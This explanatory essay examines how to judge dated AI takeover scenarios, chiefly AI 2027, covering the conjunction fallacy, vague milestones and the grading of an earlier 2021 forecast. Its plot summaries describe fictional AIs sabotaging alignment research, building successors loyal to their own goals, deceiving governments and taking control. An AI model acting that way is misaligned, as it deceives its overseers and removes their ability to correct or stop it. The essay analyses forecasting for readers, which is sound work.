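# Why dated scenarios of AI takeover are hard to evaluate, and what makes one informative

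## Dated scenarios of AI takeover and what it means to judge one

A dated scenario of AI takeover is a story about the future in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to control society step by step, with a year or month given for each step. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company from the clumsy AI assistants of 2025 to the death of nearly all humans in 2030. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including the American vice president. Kokotajlo and colleagues made concrete predictions and asked critics to do the same, which they hoped would make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right".

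A *scenario forecast*, such as *AI 2027*, is a single connected story of the future with dated events, which its authors present as plausible or likely. A *probability forecast* gives the chance that a defined event happens by a certain date, such as "a 50% chance that AI automates AI research by the end of 2028", or a spread of chances over many dates. A *milestone* is a dated event or level in a scenario that readers can compare with what happens. For example, one milestone in *AI 2027* is that the coding programs of mid-2025 score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on fixing bugs in real software.

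*Resolution criteria* are the rule, data source and judge used to decide whether a milestone was met. The rule for the coding score might be to take the highest figure that any company publishes by 31 August 2025, allowing one attempt per problem, with a named referee to settle disputes. *Lead time* is the time between the day a forecast is made and the date it is about. It is about three months for the coding score and a little over five years for the deaths in 2030. *AI takeover* means that humans lose the ability to decide or reverse what happens in society, whether suddenly or gradually. A government that can no longer switch off the AI systems running its army and power stations has lost that ability, even if there has been no violence.

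### The story told in AI 2027

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. The general-purpose ones are unreliable and few people use them, while specialised ones begin to change how programmers and researchers work. A fictional company, OpenBrain, represents whichever American firm is ahead and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI help, so one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. By late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

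In the scenario, AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027. A new model triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January, and Chinese spies steal it in February. AI then advances through four levels of capability, each of which shortens the time needed to reach the next.

| Level | Meaning | Month in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
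| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

By September, 300,000 copies of the newest model, Agent-4, are thinking at about 50 times human speed. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, because there are too few computer chips for their experiments. OpenBrain's safety staff then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research on *alignment*, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In October, a whistleblower leaks the staff's memo about this to the press. A committee of company managers and government officials has to vote on whether to keep using the model, with a Chinese rival two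 months behind, and the story branches depending on the vote.

In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals instead of the company's, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the senior people in government. During 2028 AIs direct the construction of robot factories in special economic zones, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 America and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a joint one, unaware that both AIs have been deceiving them. Humans realise that they are obsolete; most live on a lavish basic income, and leaders only appear to lead. In mid-2030 the joint AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons to take the remaining land.

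In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with an AI that turns out to be aligned. Humanity survives, though a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

### Who wrote it and what they claimed for it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led *AI 2027*. He had become known as a forecaster through a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. He worked on *AI 2027* full time with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The group, called the AI Futures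 Project, wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

It is harder to say how likely Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors thought the story in *AI 2027* was. They call it their "best guess" on the front page and give predictive accuracy as their goal. In a footnote, they describe it as something like their mode and add that their median dates are later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date with half the probability on either side, and the two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years and "never". Her mode is 2027 and her median is the end of 2029. She can write a story set in 2027 in good faith and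 still expect it to be too early.

The lead author, Kokotajlo, changed his forecast while the team was writing. At launch, Alexander (2025) reported in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI research accelerates itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the previous summer. The team kept the story's dates because 2027 was still his most likely year and because moving them "would be annoying". The other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the whole as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves roughly four chances in five that things go more slowly. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

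Some parts of *AI 2027* also reflect much firmer beliefs than others. The scenario describes its pace of progress within 2027 as roughly a median guess, and treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible. Lifland told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had forced itself to pick one specific answer for what goals the AIs end up with, and had given it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. In a footnote, the team writes that it is "not at all confident" in the legal form it chose for the contract between OpenBrain and the Defense Department, and that it wanted something concrete.

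"The most likely story" is also a less clear idea than it sounds. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the next month will never include it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. The most likely sequence of months is therefore an unusually quiet one. As a compromise, AI 2027 tries to describe what its writers thought most likely on the big matters, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, and fills in the rest with details they knew were each improbable. This approach is defensible, but it leaves a judge without a probability for most of the milestones.

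### Other dated narratives

Marius Hobbhahn published a similar story, "The next decades might be wild", in December 2022, before *AI 2027*. It moves through the coming decades in much coarser steps. Hobbhahn wrote it to picture what the world would look like if one took seriously a median estimate in the 2030s for when AI will transform the economy.

Three months after *AI 2027*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). *Advanced AI* sets out five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, to help governments decide under deep uncertainty. In the web version, *The future of AI*, each future has dated chapters and two endings, and the centre describes its figures for computing power and research automation as directional rather than precise predictions. One future, "Take-off", closely resembles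 *AI 2027*. In both, AI automates its own development and rival AIs secretly agree on a common successor. The two should not be counted as independent forecasts that agree, because Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the centre's outside advisers (the centre notes that advising did not imply endorsement).

### Takeover by event and takeover by degrees

In some scenarios, AI takes over on a particular day. In one ending of "Take-off", drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours in early 2032, and their replacements all push the same programme of robot-building. Other takeovers are too gradual to date to a day. People hand over one decision after another, usually because the AI decides better, until they can no longer take the decisions back. Some writers argue that this process, called *gradual disempowerment*, could happen without any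 AI planning it.

*AI 2027* contains both kinds, two and a half years apart. The chapter titled "Takeover" covers 2030 and includes the biological weapons. But the December 2027 chapter ends with the remark that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Nothing dramatic happens that month. The economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and people could probably still shut down Agent-5 if they tried, though hardly anyone sees a reason to. By mid-2028 the AI still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it. They still have *formal* control, the right to approve decisions, after losing *effective* control, the power to change an outcome in practice.

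If takeover means that humans lose the ability to decide or reverse what happens, then in this story takeover is complete by about the start of 2028, and the killings of 2030 are a consequence. An observer inside the story who waited for a violent event would report in 2029 that the forecast had failed. People in the story make this mistake. By 2028 they mock those who warned of disaster, because every week without treachery looks like evidence that the AI is safe.

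The opposite mistake is also possible. "Take-off", by the Centre for Future Generations, describes human leaders in 2030 who do little but approve what AIs recommend. Both of its endings start from this point. In one, the AIs mostly go on serving human welfare and governments keep some control, and in the other the AIs seize power. Someone who saw only leaders approving recommendations could not tell which ending was under way.

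### Four questions that people confuse

When a scenario's dates start to pass, people ask whether it "came true", and they may mean any of four things:

- Did the listed events happen?
- Was the timing right?
- Was the causal account right, so that events came about for the reasons the story gives?
- Was the story useful, in that it led readers to notice or prepare for something they would otherwise have missed?

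Newspapers easily confuse a change in a forecaster's beliefs with a change in the events he forecast. The Irish Examiner's headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* makes Kokotajlo's revised dates sound like a change to a schedule. The revision shows that his beliefs changed, but not that an event in the scenario failed to happen. Extinction was also only one of the scenario's two endings.

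Even the simplest of the four, whether an event happened, depends on which version of the text is being judged. In the copy of the scenario that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Defense Department quietly "begins contracting" OpenBrain directly in late 2026. On the live site it "begins scaling up contracting". A first contract would fulfill the forum version, but the live version requires existing contracts to expand.

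The coding score shows how much the four answers can differ. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, but the best scores that companies published that summer were about ten points lower, so the milestone was missed on the date given. If a model passed 85% a year later, the forecast would be right about the event but wrong about the timing.

Neither result would be much evidence about causes. In the scenario, agents get better at code because companies train them to do long pieces of work on their own, and the same skill later speeds up AI research. But the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so a model could reach 85% because it had seen the answers in training. The prediction would then come true, perhaps on time, without supporting the scenario's explanation. Conversely, agents stuck at 75% might already be doing much of the programming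 inside AI companies, which is the part of the account that the later chapters depend on.

The scenario's usefulness depended on what the reader did with it. A software firm that read it in April 2025 and began planning for programs that take instructions over Slack and change code unsupervised was probably planning for the right thing, and the ten-point shortfall did it no harm. Someone who bet on the 85% would have lost money.

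## Why adding detail makes a scenario more convincing and less probable

A bet that everything in *AI 2027* will happen is harder to win than a bet on its coding score alone. Any future in which AI agents score 85% and Chinese spies steal a model is also a future in which AI agents score 85%, but the reverse is not true. Probability theory states this as the *conjunction rule*:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

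The probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability that A happens, whether or not one affects the other. Each detail a writer adds to a scenario therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. Yet added detail often makes a scenario more convincing, because readers judge a story partly by how well its parts fit together.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chances of the others, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader could therefore find every step likely and still have to conclude that the whole story is unlikely.

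The steps of a real scenario usually depend on one another, and the calculation then needs *conditional* probabilities, which assume that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃ …) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

For example, a forecaster in April 2025 might have given a 10% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist by August 2027. If she had known that a superhuman coder would exist by March 2027, she might have said 60%. The chance of both is the chance of the coder multiplied by 60%, not by 10%.

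This can change the answer a lot. If each of the ten steps still has an 80% chance on its own, but each step after the first has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. If a single cause produces all ten steps or none of them, the chance is 80%.

Dependence between events can also lower a scenario's probability. In *AI 2027*, a memo about a dangerous AI leaks to the press shortly before a committee votes to keep using that AI. If a leak makes a vote to continue less likely, multiplying the separate chances of the two events gives too high a figure.

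In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about rapid AI progress, called the story of *AI 2027* a "house of improbable longshots". He supposed that it depends on eight critical conditions, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. Multiplying the eight chances gives 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. If the first condition has a 5% chance but each later one has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, the result is about 0.04%, which is ten million times higher. If each later condition has an 80% chance instead, the result is about 1%.

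The higher figures are more reasonable for at least some of the steps. Marcus's longshots include making AI agents reliable and inventing a new kind of AI memory. If one of these has been achieved by 2027, AI research has probably gone unusually well, which makes the other more likely too. Marcus also applies his figure to the replacement of humanity within a decade, but the eight conditions are specific to the scenario as written, and AI could take over by a route that needs only some of them.

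Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this kind of error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. An analyst can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability. Someone who cautiously lowers the probability of each of ten steps from 95% to 80% cuts the probability of the whole from 60% to 11%. Multiplying is still the right method if each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The figures may be bad guesses, but a critic then has to say which of them are too low.

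### The forecasters in Istanbul

The best-known evidence that detail misleads people comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations.

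Both groups chose from nine categories, which ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by factors of ten or more, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The second figure is more than three times as high, even though a suspension could also happen without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with oil prices, and again when they asked 245 Canadian students about a flood.

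| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Different people answered the two versions, so no forecaster contradicted himself. Those asked only about a diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, while the longer question reminded the other group of one way a break could happen. But the two averages cannot both be right. Either the detailed story made people guess too high, or the bare question made them guess too low. We can't tell which from the experiment, or from the fact that neither event happened in 1983, because the probabilities were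 so low. So reading a scenario may sometimes correct an estimate that was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

In other experiments, the same person saw both versions. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked which was more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. They found that 85% chose the second. Some psychologists blame the wording, since people may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the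 feminist bank teller as more likely. When they offered a choice of $10 bets, 56% chose the worse bet, the one on the feminist bank teller. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

Experts made this error too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of the answers ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

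### Why causes and motives persuade

An added detail is most persuasive when it explains the outcome. In one of the experiments, students read about Mr P., a secretive importer under police investigation, and ranked several conclusions the police might reach. Half of them saw the option that he had killed an employee, and the other half saw that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The second version is less probable because it excludes revenge, self-defence and every other motive. Yet 50% of the students who saw it ranked it above the option that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with only 23% of those who saw the version that gave no motive.

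*AI 2027* supplies motives of this kind throughout. For example, China steals a model, which cuts the American lead to two months, so the committee votes to keep using an AI that its own safety staff distrust. A committee might vote the same way without a theft, out of greed or because the evidence of sabotage looked weak. The theft and the vote together are therefore less probable than the vote alone, but they are easier to believe because the reader can see why the members would vote that way.

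A reader of a scenario is also in a worse position than the students who read about Linda, because those students saw both options. The reader sees only the detailed version, like the second group in Istanbul. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the Istanbul result to futurists and warns that people may accept a large package of unsupported claims because of a few strong ones at its centre. In his view, someone who has learned to avoid the mistake in a direct comparison has fixed the problem only superficially.

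### Does imagining an outcome make it seem likelier?

The experiments described so far compare how likely people think a longer and a shorter story are. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an outcome is enough to make people expect it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

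In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's wins and losses did not differ. In both experiments, some students also explained the outcome they imagined, which made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to picture, even if nobody has explained why it would happen.

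This may apply to AI scenarios, but the evidence is thin. The students were judging familiar kinds of events, and one of the measures showed no effect. People may also be harder to persuade on a question that affects their own lives. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. People told the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was decades away. The survey varied the date and not the amount of detail, so it does not contradict Carroll. It does suggest that moving a scenario's date from 2037 to 2027 may frighten readers less than the story around it does. Neither study used a text as long as *AI 2027*.

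### The objection to AI 2027 and the reply

A critic can find every step of a scenario plausible and still think the whole scenario is unlikely. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science, finds the basic elements "all individually plausible" but does not think the scenario is likely. These views are consistent. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is less than 1%.

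Kokotajlo largely agrees. When the journalist Jasmine Sun put the objection to him in an interview, *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), he replied that the chance of exactly this scenario happening is "extremely small" and falls with every added claim. He described the story as one branch in a tree of possible futures, but he expects the real future to share many of its broad features. On this view, the story represents a family of similar futures.

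Many of the details in *AI 2027* were meant only as fillers. In the story, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had asked people in Washington, but nobody knew, so it used its best guess. As he remembers it, an earlier draft had SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, becoming law. The bill failed before publication, and the final version instead has no meaningful AI regulation.

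The biological weapon of 2030 is another filler detail, though a less obvious one. Lifland told AXRP that the team considers the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, and that the weapon is just the mechanism they chose. Suppose such AIs had a 30% chance of killing almost everyone with a biological weapon and a 50% chance of doing so by some other means. The detail in the story would probably be wrong, but almost everyone would die in 80% of cases. Critics dispute that such AIs would kill anyone, but doubts about the weapon alone count against the exact story and hardly weaken the team's main claim.

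The team meant only its main claims, about timing, misalignment and the role of government, to be read as most likely. This answers the charge that the team believed every detail, but it does not fully answer Novella's objection, because the main claims also have to be true together. If each of three claims has a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, a reader should find each step more likely than not. But the chance that all three are true is about 22%, so the reader should still expect at least one to be false.

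Lifland also said that the team added a second ending partly because a single one might have made it look more confident than it was. The two endings show that the team was unsure what would follow the committee's vote, but not how unsure it was about earlier events, since both endings share the same story up to October 2027.

### Why the likeliest path is untypical

A writer cannot get around these problems by choosing the most likely event at every step, because the result is an unusually quiet story. In Lifland's example, a shock has a 3% chance of happening each month, so the most likely event in any given month is no shock. Over 36 independent months, however, the chance of at least one shock is about 67%.

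| Course of the 36 months | Probability |
|---|---|
| No shock | 33% |
| One shock, in one particular month (say, the tenth) | 1% |
| One shock, in any month | 37% |
| Two or more shocks | 29% |

The quiet path is about 32 times as likely as any one path with a single shock, but there are 36 such paths, one for each month, and together they are more likely than the quiet one. A writer who wants to show readers what kind of three years to expect should therefore include a shock, even though it will almost certainly come in the wrong month and a story without one has a better chance of being exactly right.

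The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of AI takeover, published a response called *Thoughts on AI 2027*. It calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and lists events that could interrupt it, such as tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack or a war over Taiwan. Adding a few of these would make the story more realistic in how many surprises it contains, but would make its specific sequence of events less likely. Lifland said on AXRP that the team probably should have included more such events, though each would have given critics another improbable detail to criticize.

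Leaving out shocks also affects a scenario's dates. MIRI argues that surprises can slow AI development more than they can speed it up, since better hardware might save some time, but strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could cause much longer delays. If so, a scenario without surprises will tend to predict milestones too early, even when its author has judged the normal pace of progress correctly. This is the *planning fallacy*, which also affects building schedules that allow time for each task but not for strikes or floods. A milestone may therefore be late only because of an unexpected setback, and the scenario's account of how AI improves could still be right.

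### What to give a probability to

Each main claim deserves its own probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. The probability of the exact story is not worth arguing over. The story's authors agree that it is tiny, as it would be for any scenario of that length, including a sensible one.

Tversky and Kahneman found that fewer people rate the more detailed case as more common when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. That share dropped to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11% when they also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55.

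A reader of *AI 2027* can likewise picture 100 futures that start in April 2025. AI progress is at least as fast as in the story in about 20 of them, if the story's pace is at the 80th percentile, as one of the scenario's authors also puts it in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*. If the reader thinks that the leading AIs are misaligned in 12 of those 20, and that governments fail to stop them in 6 of the 12, then a future with fast progress and misaligned, unstopped AIs has a 6% chance. If Lifland's estimate of 10% or 20% for the AIs' particular goals also holds among those 6, only about one future in 100 matches the story on all these points. Requiring the election and the weapon to match too would lower the probability further.

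With separate numbers, the reader can also see which one to change when a date passes. If AI research is still mostly human work at the end of 2027, she was right to give the fast futures only 20 in 100. Her estimate that 12 of those 20 would involve misaligned AIs may not need to change, unless she thinks the extra time will help safety researchers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, advises governments to prepare for plausible and consequential scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. It compares this with planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which is worth doing even if the crisis is unlikely. Governments still need rough probabilities, because they cannot prepare equally for every plausible scenario. Without them, a government may end up preparing for whichever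 scenario has the most convincing story.

A probability for a family of futures means little unless the forecaster says which futures it includes. "Broadly similar to *AI 2027*" might or might not include a takeover in 2045, or one in which China is not involved. Including more futures makes the forecast more likely to come true but less informative. Tversky and Kahneman similarly note that an inflation forecast of 3% to 12% is more likely to be right than one of 6% to 9%, but less useful. The forecaster has to decide which futures to include before the outcome is known, because afterwards almost any result can be called broadly similar.

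## How vague milestones avoid being proved wrong

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it is wrong. Few milestones in AI scenarios are completely unfalsifiable, but many are worded so loosely that a supporter and a critic could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

For example, a timeline Syswerda published in 2025 has AI doing "nearly all productive work" by 2028–29. If most people are still doing their old jobs in 2030, the timeline was wrong, however "productive work" is defined. The definition matters if AI does a large part of the work by then and humans do the rest.

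### What the wording can leave open

A prediction that AI will do "nearly all" work sets no threshold. In a country with 160 million workers, humans would keep the equivalent of 32 million jobs if "nearly all" means 80%, but only 1.6 million if it means 99%.

"Productive work" leaves open whose work counts and how to measure it. It could mean paid jobs in rich countries, or all the work in the world, including childcare and subsistence farming. If work is measured by counting tasks, AI systems could pass 90% of the total by writing billions of reports that no person would ever have written, even if humans did as much work as before.

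A prediction that gives a precise percentage is still vague if it doesn't say what the percentage is of. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that within three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". This could mean Anthropic's code or everyone's, and it could include throwaway scripts or only code that ends up in a product. Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense", because she did not consider the number of lines a relevant measure. Someone who counted lines inside one company might have graded it more favorably.

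Some claims can't be proved wrong because they have no date. In *My AI predictions for 2027*, Lunt, a programmer who expects AI to stall, writes that AI is "eventually going to be a major problem". A tentative date is not much better. In Taylor's collection, the AI researcher François Chollet suggests 2026, with a question mark, for the end of the AI bubble, and adds, "What cannot go on forever eventually stops." If the bubble outlasts 2026, he can say the year was only a guess. A very wide range has a similar effect. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI would learn as well as a human in five to twenty years, so nobody can show before 2045 that he was too optimistic.

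The word "could" also makes a forecast hard to disprove. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote that AI capabilities that could cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive in 2025. Taylor graded this "Likely false" because she saw no strong sign of it. But a dangerous capability can exist without anyone using it, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

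Other claims leave open who will judge whether they came true. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 people would "broadly" acknowledge a plateau in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but he did not say who has to acknowledge it. Naming a judge can help a lot. In a bet on Taylor's list, two people staked $1,000 on whether AI will have produced "any interesting math research" by the end of 2030. They didn't define "interesting", but they agreed to accept one mathematician's verdict, so the bet will have a winner.

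### Finding parallels after the event

A reader can also wait for events and then search a scenario for passages that resemble them. The forecasting company FutureSearch had built its own version of the timeline model behind *AI 2027* and reached later dates than the original forecast. A year after the scenario was published, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) listed what it called an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and the news.

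In the story, the leading AI company has sidelined or fired some "AI safety sympathizers" by May 2027 because it fears they will leak secrets. In February 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's demands. FutureSearch counted this as a parallel, since in both cases people in power treated a commitment to safety as disloyalty.

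The real event resembles the story politically, but the details differ. The story has a company acting against its own employees, whereas the real event was a government blacklisting a company over a contract dispute, 15 months earlier than in the story. A judge later blocked the designation. If someone had written a resolution rule in April 2025, such as "a leading AI company removes staff because of their sympathy for AI safety", the blacklisting would not have met it.

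Another of FutureSearch's parallels is much closer, because both the event and its cause match the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

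A list of parallels between a scenario and later events mixes close matches with loose ones and usually leaves out the failures. Suppose a scenario makes 50 independent claims, each with a 10% chance of resembling something in the next year's news. A reader should then expect five parallels even if the scenario reflects no insight, and the chance of finding at least three is about 89%. To learn anything from the matches, the reader needs to know how many claims there were and how loosely each could match.

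FutureSearch's writer conceded that it is "hard to evaluate a story for accuracy", since he could not measure how many details were right or how close they came. He did note that there had been little news from China, which has a major part in the story. He moved his forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, and a list of this kind can't support a much bigger change.

### Grading a forecast from 2021

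Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", is a better test, because its last year has arrived. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) went through it with him year by year in an interview for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Prediction made in 2021 | What happened, as Collier and Kokotajlo judged it | Result |
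|---|---|---|
| By 2023, models cost over $100 million to train and earn the money back | Both happened | Hit |
| In 2025, developers care less about size than about running models for longer before they answer | Reasoning models and AI agents became the focus | Hit |
| The age of the AI assistant begins in 2026 | It began | Hit |
| America and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | The fight began in 2022 | Wrong year |
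| A language model plays the board game Diplomacy well in 2025 | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022 | Wrong year |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Billions do, according to Kokotajlo | Too low |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse, and new factories were late | Miss |
| AI propaganda surges and political groups move to separate internets | Neither happened on that scale | Miss |

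Kokotajlo's correct predictions are impressive for 2021, though he was right about one of them for the wrong reason. AI agents arrived when he predicted, but he expected companies to create them by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy. Companies trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

A prediction without a number is hard to judge, as Kokotajlo's prediction about chip factories shows. He thinks he overestimated how fast companies would build them, but told Collier that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge how wrong or right they were". Collier called him "directionally correct" because companies had started many factories, but she did not think any were producing chips in 2024. If he had forecast how many factories would be working by the end of 2024, they could have compared his forecast with the actual number.

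The prediction about propaganda was even harder to check. Kokotajlo first said that he had basically got it wrong. Later in the conversation he said that the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or close to nothing. The people who run bot networks have the evidence and do not publish it. The prediction that the internet would split is easier to check, and it did not happen. In the 2021 story, Western liberals and conservatives end up using entirely different technology, but many left-wing users stayed on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. One reader commented that Kokotajlo had been right because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems influence people in subtler ways. If that counts, almost any future with popular chatbots would have fulfilled the prediction.

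### Who grades, and compared with whom

Authors sometimes grade their own forecasts strictly. Taylor marked one of her predictions false because language models had improved faster than she expected. But authors also decide what their text meant. When Collier suggested that optimists about AI underestimate how long physical projects take, Kokotajlo replied that chip factories were his only such mistake. He had not predicted robots everywhere, and he had predicted that there would be no self-driving cars. Whether the factories were one error or part of a pattern depends on which of his claims a reader groups together.

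Hindsight makes this worse, because it is hard to remember how a sentence read before the outcome was known. The 2021 essay describes "bureaucracies" of models that call on one another and check one another's work, but it does not mention "agents" in the modern sense. Kokotajlo treats these as the same idea under different names, which seems fair, but he and Collier equated them in 2026, when they already knew the outcome.

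The record of "What 2026 Looks Like" also lacks a comparison with what other well-informed people expected in 2021. The essay may look prescient only because most readers then knew little about AI. Thane (2025), commenting on the online forum LessWrong, asked whether someone who knew as much about AI in 2021 as he did by 2025 would have found the essay ordinary. *AI 2027* seemed to him like the default forecast of people who follow AI closely, and he suggested that the earlier essay had perhaps been the same for a much smaller group.

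Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him at the time that the forecast seemed "about right". If so, its accuracy is a reason to listen to well-informed insiders in general, and weaker evidence that Kokotajlo is better than the rest of them. He didn't see much of a difference between the two. He thinks the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things while nobody else does, then extrapolate simply. By 2025 many more people were paying attention, so the same method should give him less of an advantage.

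But the insiders had read the essay before they agreed with it, and a story can seem obvious once someone has told it. A proper comparison would have asked several of them in August 2021 for their own predictions on the same points. It is too late for that, but a cruder test is to ask which hits someone could have predicted by assuming that 2026 would be much like 2021. Nobody making that assumption would have predicted hundreds of millions of chatbot users, so Kokotajlo deserves credit for that hit, even though his figure was too low.

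### Sceptics can be just as vague

Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded had overestimated AI. She points out a selection effect, because people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect striking progress. Sceptics who make no specific predictions are left out of the grading.

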